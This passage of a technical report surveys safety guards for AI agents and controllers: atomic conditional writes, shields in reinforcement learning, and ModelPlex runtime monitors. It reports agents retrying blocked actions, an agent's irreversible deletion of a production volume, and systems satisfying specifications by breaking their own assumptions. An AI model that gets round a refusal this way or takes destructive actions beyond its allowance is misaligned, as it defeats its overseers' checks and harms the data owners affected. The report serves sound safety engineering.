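That second check is easy to leave out. AWS's *Optimistic locking with version number*, a guide to Amazon's DynamoDB database, includes sample code for updating a shop's stock. The code subtracts the quantity sold only if the version is unchanged. If the write fails, it reads the new version and tries again, but it never tests whether enough stock is left. Suppose the shop has ten bananas, one customer orders eight, and another buys five just before that order goes through. The first attempt to record the order for eight fails, the retry succeeds, and the recorded stock falls to minus three. The sample is only meant to illustrate versioning, but anyone who copied it into an agent's tool would have an atomic write without the stock check.

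A language model can make the same mistake when deciding what to do after a refusal. Zheng and colleagues showed small models 1,839 blocked actions, none of which was safe to retry. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the record, but 1.6% of the time when they were told which condition had failed and given the current value. A guard that compares only versions could let such a retry through if it included the new version number.

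The write can instead test the condition the action depends on, as the condition guard did. If the last line of the command ends with `balance >= 400` in place of the version, no retry can overdraw the account. If another program has just changed the record, the PostgreSQL database checks this condition again on the updated record.

A database transaction extends the idea to several reads and writes, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. A transaction alone is not always enough, because many databases by default let others change a record between a transaction's read and its write. Zheng and colleagues tested two stricter arrangements. One locks the record when the transaction reads it, and the other makes the database detect conflicts and force a retry. Neither allowed an unsafe write under the declared conditions. Their median times were 0.52 and 0.68 milliseconds,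 compared with 0.19 for a single conditional write, all far shorter than the seconds a model spends planning. The lock makes other writers wait, so the program should take it only after the model or the person has decided.

The check also has to be inside the transaction. Fernandez still classes a system as split if the program gets a decision from an outside policy engine before starting the transaction, even if the transaction itself is flawless.

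Processors have a similar instruction, compare-and-swap, which replaces a value in memory only if the value still matches the one read earlier. It can miss a change that has since been reversed. If the balance went from 500 to 300 and back, a comparison of balances would find no difference, though a version number would have gone up twice. This is harmless for the transfer because the money is back in the account.

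Agents often reach other systems through HTTP, which has its own conditional write. MDN's *HTTP conditional requests* explains that a server can label each version of a document with a string called an ETag. A client that wants to change the document sends the label back in an `If-Match` header. If the document has changed since that version, the server rejects the request with the error "412 Precondition Failed".

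Agents cannot count on this protection. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, requires a server to evaluate `If-Match` before it carries out the request, but Thomson (2025) confirmed on the HTTP working group's mailing list that this binds only servers that choose to support the header. Jurkovikj (2026), in *HTTP Profile for Synchronized Resource State*, a draft proposal, observes that typical services provide no ETag, tie it to just one format of the data, or do not enforce the condition. Under the draft, services that adopt it should also reject an agent's write if the header is missing. Until such rules are common, an operator can test a server by sending a harmless update with an outdated ETag. If the server accepts the update, the header gives no protection there.

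### One controller for the check and the change

All of these tools work because a single system holds the facts and makes the change. Even within one database, the programs that use it may have to cooperate. Zheng and colleagues studied an operation that deletes a stored file if nothing in a separate table refers to it. They made the delete command itself check for references, which worked when a reference was already saved. But when another program was partway through adding one, the command still deleted the file in all 100 trials, because it read the table as it stood before the other program finished. This left a reference to a deleted file. The problem disappeared when both programs took the same lock before checking, so every program that adds references has to take that lock.

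Joining the check to the action is harder when the facts are in another system. In the same study, one arrangement checked the agent's authorisation with a separate service and then wrote to the database. When the experimenters revoked the authorisation between the two steps, the write still went ahead. This made 9.1% of all decisions in the test unsafe, the share expected if one of eleven conditions always failed. When changes came at random times, the rate never exceeded 0.5%. An operator might accept that rate for routine work, but it depends on how often permissions are revoked and assumes that nobody deliberately times a revocation to fall between the check and the write.

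*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside services to offer interfaces for taking part in an agent's transactions, but many effects have no such interface. An ordinary mail server, for example, cannot be told to send a message only if the customer's account is still open. *Atomix* (2026) holds back irreversible effects until the surrounding transaction commits, so an agent that abandons its plan halfway has not already sent the emails. Another common method, the transactional outbox, saves the message to a queue in the same transaction as the check, and a separate program sends it afterwards. This joins the check only to the queueing, so the account may close before the message is sent. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) notes that such methods, even with protection against duplicates, do not guarantee that an effect in a different system happens exactly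 once.

A payment to another institution has the same limit. The sender's bank can check the balance and withdraw the money in one step, but it does not control whether the recipient's account is still open when the payment arrives. Whether a physical movement is safe often depends on where people are. A robot arm can confirm that its path is clear and start to move, and somebody can then step into the path. A fence with a locked gate keeps people out, much as a lock on a database record keeps other processes from changing it, but few robots outside factories can be fenced off.

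Fernandez, who also designed the Agent Control Protocol, classifies it as atomic because it issues and consumes a single-use token in one ledger operation. That joins the check to the ledger entry, but if the token then releases an email or a payment elsewhere, the effect comes later and in another system. The protocol would better fit Fernandez's term "partially atomic" in those uses, since the term covers systems that join the check and the action for only part of the relevant state.

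### Effects that the test leaves out

An atomic system guarantees that every action was admissible at the moment it ran. The operator from the start of the report needs something further, that every admissible action leads to a safe state:

*If Adm(s, a) is true and s is safe, then T(s, a) is safe.*

Fernandez takes the admissibility test as given, so the theorem doesn't support this premise. Even if Railway's `volumeDelete` had checked its token and deleted the volume in one indivisible step, PocketOS would still have lost its database.

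An experiment by Lyu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often unsafe actions get through when a condition is missing. Their prototype follows recorded links from each changed fact to the conditions that depend on it. They randomly removed the link to the one condition that should have stopped the action. With 1% of these links missing, 0.95% of the unsafe actions got through, and with 10% missing, 9.97% did, because nothing else in the prototype made up for the missing links.

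The bank transfer can go wrong in the same way even if no other payment occurs between the check and the transfer. The balance is 500 dollars, and the database confirms that it covers 400 and moves the money in a single step. The next morning, a rent payment of 300 dollars fails because only 100 is left. A stricter condition that subtracts upcoming payments would have prevented this if somebody had thought of the rent and the bank's records had included it.

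## A shield built on a false assumption about its environment

The missed rent payment is a harm that appears some time after an action that looked fine. Software can search for such harms in advance if it has a model of what may happen next. The search produces a shield, which blocks any action after which the environment could force the system to break a rule.

### A game against the environment

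*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted an earlier kind of shield to agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Without a shield, it has to do something harmful before it can learn not to.

One of their examples is a controller for a 100-litre hot water tank, which learns to save energy by opening and closing the inflow valve. Water flows out at up to 1 litre a second and, when the valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

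An engineer supplies these safety rules and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of what the environment may do after each action. The tank's abstraction gives only the limits on the flows, because the exact flows are unknown. Software treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes any move the abstraction allows, the system responds with an action, and the system loses if a rule is broken. The software works backwards from the losing states to find the winning region, the set of states from which the system can keep the rules forever, whichever allowed moves the environment makes. The shield permits an action only if every outcome possible under the abstraction stays inside that region.

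The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because the valve must then stay open for three seconds. At 94 litres, 6 more litres could flow in during that time and fill the tank, but a guard that checked only the current level would still let the agent open the valve. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank, so the shield keeps water flowing in until the level reaches 4.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield waits for the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe, which also works with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both types enforce the rules, always leave at least one action available, and block an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could turn it into a violation.

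The proof requires the abstraction to cover everything the real environment can do. If the environment makes a move outside the abstraction, the system wins the game, whatever happens afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, since a shield only has to work in environments that match its model. They say the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and argue that this need is unavoidable.

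### Labels for states and actions

The game uses symbols such as "methane present" and "pump on", so it needs a way to translate the real world into them. Alshiekh and colleagues use one function, which maps real states to labels. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses two. The state labelling function L_S turns a real state *s* into true-or-false statements about the environment, and the action labelling function L_A does the same for a concrete action *a*. The shield allows *a* in *s* if the labels L_A(*a*) and L_S(*s*) satisfy its rules.

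The proof therefore covers a sequence of labels. Suppose a mine's methane detector hangs near the entrance while gas gathers around the pump. L_S gives the label "no methane", the shield allows the pump to run, and a spark ignites the gas. The labels still satisfy every rule. L_A can fail too, for instance if "pump off" labels a command that has no effect because a relay is stuck, or one that also starts a ventilation fan with a sparking motor. A shield receives only labels, so the two-line proof about mixed labels also applies to it.

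### The mine pump

Georgescu and colleagues test their shield on a standard problem in control software. Water collects in a mine and a pump has to remove it, but running the pump in methane risks an explosion. The original specification has two rules and two assumptions:

- **Rule 1:** if the water is high, the pump is on at the next step.
- **Rule 2:** if methane is present, the pump is off at the next step.
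- **Assumption 1:** if the pump has run for two steps in a row, the water is not high at the next step.
- **Assumption 2:** high water and methane never occur together.

The rules are G(highwater → X pump) and G(methane → X ¬pump), where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The second assumption is G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane).

Assumption 2 is not guaranteed to hold in a mine. Georgescu and colleagues include it for simplicity, and without it no controller could keep both rules. In a follow-up paper, *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) warn more generally that engineers may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible, whether or not they describe the environment where the controller will operate.

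Under the assumptions, a simple safe strategy is to run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane, and to keep it off otherwise. The shield is more permissive, because it also lets the agent pump early when electricity is cheap.

| High water | Methane | Pump settings the shield allows next |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | On or off |
| Yes | No | On |
| No | Yes | Off |
| Yes | Yes | None |

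In the last row, Rule 1 requires the pump to be on and Rule 2 requires it to be off. The formal guarantee is that if the assumptions hold, the rules hold. When an assumption is false, this guarantee is satisfied whatever the pump does, so it doesn't protect against a flood or an explosion.

The shield may not even behave sensibly after the gas has cleared. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a system with the same structure. The system must grant two kinds of request, but never both at once, and its designers assume the two never arrive together. If they do so even once, the system may ignore every later request and still satisfy its specification. The software that generates the controller can use this freedom, for example to make a circuit smaller.

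Bloem and colleagues also point out that a system can satisfy such a specification by making the assumption false itself. They compare this to a football coach who promises a win as long as no player is injured, and then injures one. The type of specification used for the mine pump prevents some of these cases, because the system must keep its safety rules at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption.

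### Noticing the violation and repairing the rules

Georgescu and colleagues add a program called the Environment Checker, which compares the labels with the assumptions at every step. When methane and high water coincide, it raises a flag and pauses the agent, and a repair procedure starts:

1. **Weaken the assumptions.** A learning program receives the recorded events and looks for weaker assumptions that allow them. For the mine, it can simply delete Assumption 2.
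2. **Test whether a controller exists.** A second program checks whether any controller could keep the original rules under the new assumptions. If one could, the program builds a new shield and the repair is finished.
3. **Weaken the rules.** If none could, the second program produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program uses it to propose weaker rules, and the two programs repeat the exchange until a controller exists.
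4. **Build a new shield** from the weakened specification.

The mine fails the test in step 2 because high water and methane can now occur together. Georgescu and colleagues keep Rule 2 and weaken Rule 1 to G(highwater ∧ ¬methane → X pump), so the pump must run when the water is high and there is no methane. In the last row of the table, the shield allows only "off".

A theorem about the repair establishes that if the original specification had a controller, the new one has a controller too, and its assumptions allow the recorded violation. The new assumptions and rules each permit everything the old ones did. The theorem does not limit how much weaker the rules may become. The 2026 follow-up notes that replacing every assumption and rule with "true" would meet the same conditions. The search reaches such an empty specification only if the less drastic repairs fail.

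The theorem is also worded as if the search always succeeds. The procedure comes from *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2023), which reports success in almost all of its benchmark cases.

### Results on the mine pump and Seaquest

The agents trained in a simulated mine where high water and methane never coincided, and the experimenters then evaluated them in one where the two could coincide. Rewards are negative because they add up penalties for electricity, switching and high water, so a figure closer to zero is better.

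| Controller | Evaluation episodes that kept the repaired rules | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, original shield that lets any action through when none is allowed | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, shield with repair | 100% | −765 |

The agent with the original shield spent 99% of its time in states where the shield still allowed some action. In the remaining 1%, the agent could take any action, and every evaluation episode included pumping in methane.

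The repairing shield's 100% compliance is measured against the repaired rules. An episode in which the water stays high while methane lingers therefore counts as a success, even though it breaks the engineers' original rule. The fixed controller with the repaired rules complied equally well, but at a higher cost. With repair, nobody had to know the new rule beforehand.

The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. In the original model, each step under water uses one unit of oxygen. In the evaluation, the rate doubled once the oxygen fell to 48 units out of 64. An agent with the original shield never ran out of oxygen during training, but its success rate in the evaluation was zero. The agent with the repairing shield succeeded in every episode, with an average reward of 58.8, compared with 75.6 for a shield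 built from the repaired model in advance. Agents trained with two methods that discourage unsafe behaviour without a shield also never ran out of oxygen, but they were so cautious that they earned a reward of only about 20.

The original shield may have made its agent worse at managing oxygen. That agent spent 71% of its evaluation time in states from which it could still avoid running out of oxygen, compared with 83% for an agent with no shield. But Georgescu and colleagues suspect that the agent without a shield played worse, so enemies destroyed it before oxygen became a problem.

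The evaluation covered 100 episodes, 20 for each of five training runs. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 episodes is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and every episode tested the same change. The engineers had also anticipated that change. The full specification already contains a variable called `faster_rate`, with assumptions that it never switches on, and the recorded repair deleted one of those assumptions. The mine's specification likewise had labels for both water and methane. But if running the pump flooded a neighbouring tunnel, no label would change and the checker would not flag the flooding.

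### What the repair costs

After the repair, an operator could no longer tell a safety reviewer that the pump always runs when the water is high. The mine can now flood for as long as the methane lasts. Georgescu and colleagues partly make up for this by adding a rule that high water must eventually clear. No controller can keep that rule if methane may stay forever, so they also assume that, again and again, the mine will be free of methane for two steps in a row. No finite record can contradict this assumption, since the gas might still clear later. The checker can only warn that the mine has gone a long time without two such steps.

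Someone also has to decide which rule to give up. In the 2026 follow-up, Georgescu and colleagues rename the mine pump's variables *a*, *b* and *c*. One repair then keeps "*a* requires *c*" and the other keeps "*b* forbids *c*", and there is no logical reason to prefer either. Only a person who knows that *b* is methane can see that one repair risks a flood and the other an explosion. The earlier paper describes the repair as autonomous, but its choice of Rule 2 depends on that same knowledge. Engineers could rank the rules in advance so that nobody has to choose during an emergency.

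A careless repair gives up more than it needs to. If the procedure for the mine could only delete rules, the pump would either run all the time or never run. The follow-up finds a similar loss in an example from the 2023 work, where a controller shares a data connection on a chip between two devices. The original specification assumes that nobody ever locks the connection. After one lock, the older procedure dropped both that assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. A milder repair, assuming only that every lock eventually ends, would have kept all the original rules. But no finite record can disprove this assumption either, so the stronger guarantee depends on something harder to check.

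Timing is a more serious problem, because the checker detects a violation only after it happens. That is early enough in the simulated mine, because the labels show high water and methane together before the pump has responded, and the agent can pause for the repair. In a real mine, the water would keep rising during the pause, and Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exchanges between the two programs can be slow for large specifications.

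By a rough calculation, the submarine in Seaquest needs 23 steps to surface from the maximum depth of 92, rising 4 units per step. When the rate of oxygen use doubled, 48 units were left, enough for 24 steps, so an agent that turned back immediately could have surfaced from any depth. If the rate had doubled with 30 units left and the submarine at the bottom, the position would have been safe under the old model, with 7 units to spare. Under the new one, the oxygen would have lasted only 15 steps, and no shield could have saved the submarine.

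Georgescu and colleagues state, as a corollary of their theorem, that the current state always lies in the new winning region. The properties they cite don't establish this, because they concern what a controller can achieve from the start, and the submarine reached its position under the old shield. At PocketOS there was no time for a repair, because the deletion was the first sign that the volume did not belong only to staging. After an irreversible action, a repair can only protect other databases.

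Other designers accept some failures and try to limit them. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012) calls a system robust if finitely many failures of the environment cause only finitely many failures of the system. That is a sensible goal for a controller that occasionally drops a request, but it may not be enough for a mine, which a single failure could destroy.

### Learning the model from experience

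A shield can tolerate many errors in its model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves this for agents that see only part of their environment. If the specification only lists states to avoid, the model's probabilities can all be wrong. The model may also contain transitions that never occur, which at worst make the shield stricter. But it must include every transition that the real system can make. Otherwise, a shield with the same hard guarantee is generally impossible. The mine's model broke this condition by leaving out the transition into high water and methane together.

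One response is to learn the transitions from the agent's experience. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that starts with no model of the environment. As the agent explores, an algorithm records which actions led to which outcomes and merges situations that appear to behave alike. A program regularly rebuilds the shield from the result. Because of the merging, the shield can block an action the agent has never tried in its current situation if that action did harm in a similar one.

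The safety theorem states that every strategy the shield permits satisfies the specification if the learned model is an abstraction of the real system. The model is an abstraction if any sequence of moves possible in the real system is also possible in the model and produces the same outputs. The theorem also assumes that the system is deterministic once the agent and the environment have both moved.

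Early in training, the model is far from meeting this condition. The shield treats unexplored actions as safe, since blocking them all would leave the agent unable to learn. Blocking an action can also leave the data permanently incomplete, because the agent never sees what that action would have done. Waga and colleagues argue that the shield still becomes safe in the limit if the agent eventually explores every available action and its episodes are long enough to reach every state. They don't identify a point in training when an operator could say the limit has been reached.

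In experiments, the learned shield reduced harmful episodes during training on all seven benchmarks. In a car-racing game the reduction was about 77%. In a small grid where a robot has to avoid the walls and another robot, the average number of harmful episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the finished controllers were slightly less safe than those trained without a shield (73% of test episodes without harm, against 80%). A learned shield suits a simulator, where a crash does no real damage, but in the mine it would learn the danger of running the pump in methane from an actual explosion.

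### Allowing for a range of models

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn about the environment in a separate step, before using the shield. They take samples to estimate how likely each outcome of each action is, and keep a range for each probability instead of a single figure. The shield then has to work for the worst combination of probabilities within those ranges.

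The shield's guarantee is probabilistic. The operator sets a limit *p* on the chance of ever breaking the safety rules, and the shield treats *p* as a budget. It allows a choice only if the worst-case risk fits within what is left of the budget. Suppose 4.5% remains, and an action has a 1% to 3% chance of breaking a rule immediately and otherwise leads to a state where the risk from then on is at most 2%. A shield that used the midpoint of the 1% to 3% range would calculate 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 4.0%, and allow the action. The robust shield uses the top of the range, calculates 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 4.9%, and blocks it.

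Two theorems support the method. The first covers the model with ranges. If an upper bound on the worst-case risk at the start is at most *p*, every strategy that complies with the shield breaks the rules with probability at most *p*, whichever probabilities in the ranges apply, and the agent always has a permitted choice. The second extends this limit to the real system, provided that all the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. Sampling can support that condition only at a chosen confidence level, which was 95% in the experiments.

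The experimenters compared robust shields with shields built from single estimates in three simulated environments, including a version of Pacman. With small and moderate numbers of samples, the single-estimate shields often missed the required safety level, while the robust ones met it. The robust shields earned less reward until they had more data, and with too few samples the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the required level. Each safety figure came from only 15 episodes in each of three runs, so the experiments are a fairly coarse check on the theorems.

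A robust shield handles wrong probabilities better than missing transitions. If an outcome never appears in 1,000 samples of an action, a 95% interval for its probability still extends to about 0.37%, and more samples lower that limit but never bring it to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore need outside knowledge to rule the outcome out. In some of their experiments the shield's designer already knows which transitions are possible, and in the others the designer knows a minimum probability for any possible transition. If that minimum is 0.1%, it takes about 3,700 samples of an action, all with the same result, to rule out any other result at 95% confidence, and more if that confidence has to cover the whole model.

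If the original engineers listed the mine's possible transitions, they would leave out high water with methane, and the new theorem would depend on the same false assumption. An assumed minimum probability of one in a thousand would be wrong if the two coincided once in ten thousand steps. The samples also have to come from the environment where the agent will work. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew theirs from the simulator in which they later ran the agent, but the mine-pump agents trained in one mine and then worked in another.

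## Comparing a machine's behaviour with its verified model

The shields for the mine and the submarine failed because their models left something out, and a proof about any physical machine can fail in the same way. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of a file that contains a model of a bouncing ball. Renaming the file "car" and proving the model safe would not make any car safer. One response is to keep the model and its proof, and check whether the machine's behaviour still fits the model while it runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that derives such checks from the model by proof.

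### From a proof to a run-time check

Their running example is a water tank with level *x* and maximum level *m*. At least once every ε seconds, a controller reads the level and sets the flow *f*, which is negative when the tank drains. The model has two parts:

- **Controller:** it may choose any flow with −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε. The upper limit is the fastest inflow that cannot overfill the tank before the controller runs again.
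- **Plant:** the level changes at the rate *f* for at most ε seconds and never falls below zero.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for models that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. Its users can prove that the level in this tank model always stays between 0 and *m*. A real tank may differ from the model because a valve leaks or a clock runs slow, so ModelPlex checks whether some run of the model leads from one set of readings to the next.

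That question is too slow to answer directly while the machine runs, because it covers every flow the controller might have chosen and every way the level might have moved. The theorem prover therefore simplifies it beforehand:

1. It removes the model's outer loop, since checking one cycle at a time is enough.
2. It rewrites "the controller chooses a flow" as "there is a flow such that…".
3. It replaces the differential equation for the level with its solution, which is the old level plus flow times elapsed time.
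4. It substitutes the observed flow and elapsed time for the unknown ones.

The prover can't finish this proof, because the answer depends on readings that do not exist yet. What remains is ordinary arithmetic, and this becomes the monitor. If *x* is the old level and *x*⁺, *f*⁺ and *t*⁺ are the new level, the flow and the elapsed time, the monitor for the tank is:

−1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε, *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺, *x* ≥ 0, *x*⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε

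Because the prover justifies every simplification, the model could have produced any readings that satisfy the formula. The central theorem is that if the machine starts in a state the model allows, and every successive pair of readings passes, the machine's latest state is safe. The proof is by induction, like the operator's argument from the three-month log. Each passing pair corresponds to a step the model could have made. These steps join into a single run of the model, and the original proof covers all such runs.

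The operator had to assume in advance that every approved action leads from a safe state to a safe state. ModelPlex instead tests each step, but it can do so only after the step has happened, so the theorem covers the run up to the latest reading. The theorem also assumes that the readings are exact and that the monitor covers every variable that matters to safety.

### Checks before and after the action

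ModelPlex's *controller monitor* checks each decision on its own, before it reaches the actuators (the valves, motors or brakes). For the tank, it tests whether the chosen flow is within the limits. If not, the machine discards the decision and uses a fail-safe action that the proof covers, such as draining the tank. The monitor needs only the controller's output, so the controller can be any program. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), the controller is a neural network that drives a car on a highway.

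The *model monitor* runs at the start of the next cycle and uses the whole formula, including the equation for the level, so it also detects a mistake in the model of the plant.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a controller that ran every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller chose an unsafe inflow, and the controller monitor replaced it before any water moved. Between 12 and 14 seconds, they added an unexpected inflow of 0.05 per second. The controller monitor could not detect this because the controller's decision was correct. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, when the extra water had raised the level by 0.1 but the tank still had enough room for the fail-safe action to work.

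### A ground robot

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, applied the approach to robots that steer around obstacles. They modelled a well-known method for choosing a robot's speed and path, called the dynamic window algorithm. Since no robot can stop other things from running into it, they had to decide what "safe" should mean, and they proved four versions:

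- **Static safety:** the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.
- **Passive safety:** the robot is never moving when a collision happens.
- **Passive friendly safety:** the robot also leaves moving obstacles enough room to avoid it.
- **Passive orientation safety:** the robot is responsible only for the area its sensors cover.

A robot with passive safety alone may stop directly in front of a vehicle that has no time to brake. Mitsch and colleagues also proved that the robot can still reach a waypoint and cross an intersection, so a robot that never moved would not count as a success.

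The proofs give formulas for how far the robot must be from an obstacle before it may speed up or change course. Take a robot that can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. At 1.25 metres from the nearest obstacle, it may travel at up to 1.48 m/s if all obstacles are stationary, but only 0.77 m/s if they can move at 1 m/s.

The theorem prover derived a controller monitor from the model for passive safety. The monitor first checks that the obstacle's measured speed does not exceed the assumed maximum. It then allows the robot to brake fully, remain stopped or, if the distance formula permits, choose a new acceleration and curve. It allows full braking at any distance because the brakes always work in the model. The monitor is small and quick to evaluate. For a robot of this kind, Mitsch and Platzer's software derived one with 108 operators in about 23 seconds.

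In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proof to the executable program and tried the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware. Experiments in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) showed that the model's physical assumptions held in practice, but also showed a trade-off between keeping to the model and performing well.

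### Braking on ice

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s, and its model assumes that the brakes slow it at 5 m/s². Its predicted stopping distance is 10 metres, from the formula *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is the speed and *b* the deceleration. The controller starts to brake 15 metres from an obstacle, and the controller monitor approves this. But the road is icy, and the real deceleration is 2 m/s².

| | In the model | On the ice |
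|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance from 10 m/s | 10 m | 25 m |
| Speed after 0.1 s of braking | 9.5 m/s | 9.8 m/s |
| Distance left to the obstacle | 14.0 m | 14.0 m |
| Distance still needed to stop | 9.0 m | 24.0 m |

After a tenth of a second, the model monitor compares 9.8 with 9.5 and correctly reports that the vehicle isn't behaving like its model, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s.

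A controller can withdraw a wrong decision before the actuators receive it, but a wrong model can be detected only through its effects, after the machine has acted on it. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove a theorem for each case. If the controller monitor rejects a decision, switching to the fail-safe action keeps the machine safe. If the model monitor finds a mismatch, starting the fail-safe action at the beginning of that step would have kept the machine safe, but the monitor could not have detected the mismatch by then.

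Both theorems also assume that the plant follows the model once the fail-safe action begins. This assumption is false on the ice too, because the fail-safe action is to brake, which the vehicle is already doing.

### Safety margins

One remedy is to assume weaker brakes. If the model uses a deceleration of 2 m/s², the vehicle starts braking 25 metres from the obstacle and stops in time on ice. However, it must also drive more slowly on dry roads. With 15 metres of clear road, it could travel at 12.2 m/s under the original model but only 7.7 m/s under the revised one. The formulas for the ground robot include margins of this kind, with terms for errors in position and speed and a factor for weak brakes.

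ModelPlex also has a *prediction monitor*, which provides a safety margin without changing the main model. Engineers state how far the plant might deviate from the model. Before each action, the monitor checks whether any deviation within that bound could take the machine out of its safe region before the next cycle. If so, ModelPlex substitutes the fail-safe action.

This works against brief disturbances but not against ice, because the monitor checks only one cycle ahead. Suppose the cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the engineers allow for a deceleration as low as 2 m/s². The original proof's safe region contains every state from which the vehicle could stop at 5 m/s². When braking begins, the monitor predicts a speed between 9.5 and 9.8 m/s after one cycle, with 14 metres left. A vehicle with good brakes needs 9.6 metres to stop from 9.8 m/s, so the check passes. The check first fails after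 0.9 seconds, when 6.8 metres remain and the vehicle needs 16.8 metres to stop on the ice. The model used in the safety proof must therefore include any deviation that could last for the whole stop.

Mitsch and Platzer state that safety cannot be guaranteed if the real system may differ from the model without bound, because no margin can cover an unlimited error. The engineers therefore still rely on a claim about the world, such as "the brakes always achieve at least 2 m/s²", though this claim is easier to satisfy than the original one.

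### Noisy and missing measurements

A monitor that accepted only a reading of exactly 9.5 m/s would raise an alarm almost every time, because every speedometer has some error. The 2018 paper extends ModelPlex to sensors whose error stays within a known limit. The controller must choose actions that are safe for *every* true state compatible with its readings. The monitor accepts two successive readings if *some* pair of compatible true states fits the model. Mitsch and Platzer prove that these two requirements together keep the true state safe, provided the sensor error stays within the limit.

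The monitor treats unmeasured quantities in a similar way. For example, if the brakes may be somewhat stronger or weaker than commanded, it checks whether any braking strength within the assumed range would explain the change in speed.

Allowing for sensor error can hide a real problem. Suppose the speedometer can be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s in either direction. The change between two successive readings can then differ from the model's prediction by up to 0.4 m/s through sensor error alone. On the ice, the vehicle loses 0.3 m/s less speed in each tenth of a second than the model predicts. If the readings happen to be accurate, a monitor that compares only successive speeds will pass every pair until the crash.

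Mitsch and Platzer solve this by carrying forward a range of possible true values, which each new reading can narrow. After 0.2 seconds, the shortfall has grown to 0.6 m/s, which sensor error cannot explain, so this monitor detects the mismatch with 13 metres left. In their own example, an aircraft measures the constant speed of another aircraft. The monitor that compares pairs of readings misses two steps of gradual drift, but the one that keeps a history detects it.

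In simulations, the monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect, even with imprecise actuators, but made some mistakes when the sensors were noisy. These extensions make monitors usable on real machines and can reveal a slow drift sooner, but the vehicle on the ice would still not have the 25 metres it needs.

### Several candidate models

The cautious vehicle drives slowly on dry roads because its model never learns that the road is dry. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

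1. It discards every candidate whose model monitor cannot explain the last change of state.
2. It finds the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining candidates permit.
3. A learning program chooses one of those actions.

Suppose the vehicle has two candidate models, a dry road where it decelerates at 5 m/s² and an icy road where it decelerates at 2 m/s². It must be able to stop in time under both, so it begins to brake 25 metres from the obstacle. If its speed after a tenth of a second is 9.5 m/s, it discards the icy model, releases the brakes and stops later. If its speed is 9.8 m/s, it discards the dry model, keeps braking and stops just in time. The vehicle gets the same information as before, but now early enough to use it.

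The vehicle could also find out earlier by braking briefly 60 metres away. A second version of the algorithm favours such experiments, which are safe under every remaining candidate model and rule out at least one. Fulton and Platzer prove that if a safe action can always rule out any false candidate, the probability that any false candidate remains tends to zero.

If the candidates had included "production uses this volume", the same rule would have blocked the deletion at PocketOS until a lookup ruled that candidate out.

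Fulton and Platzer's software modifies a model and its proof together, so engineers don't have to write each candidate from scratch. For instance, it can add a disturbance to the motion or let a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

They tested the method in simulation on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. An unknown factor that changed between episodes, but not within them, altered the effect of the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes and earned a higher total reward than an earlier method that used a single model, which had 204 crashes. In another simulation, a car had to pass an intersection with another car in it and then avoid a pedestrian who might or might not step into the road. The program restored the full set of candidates between the two tasks.

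The experiments started from a set of models that contained the true one, as the safety theorem requires. They therefore support the claim that the method works when this central assumption holds, but they do not test what happens when the true model is missing from the set.

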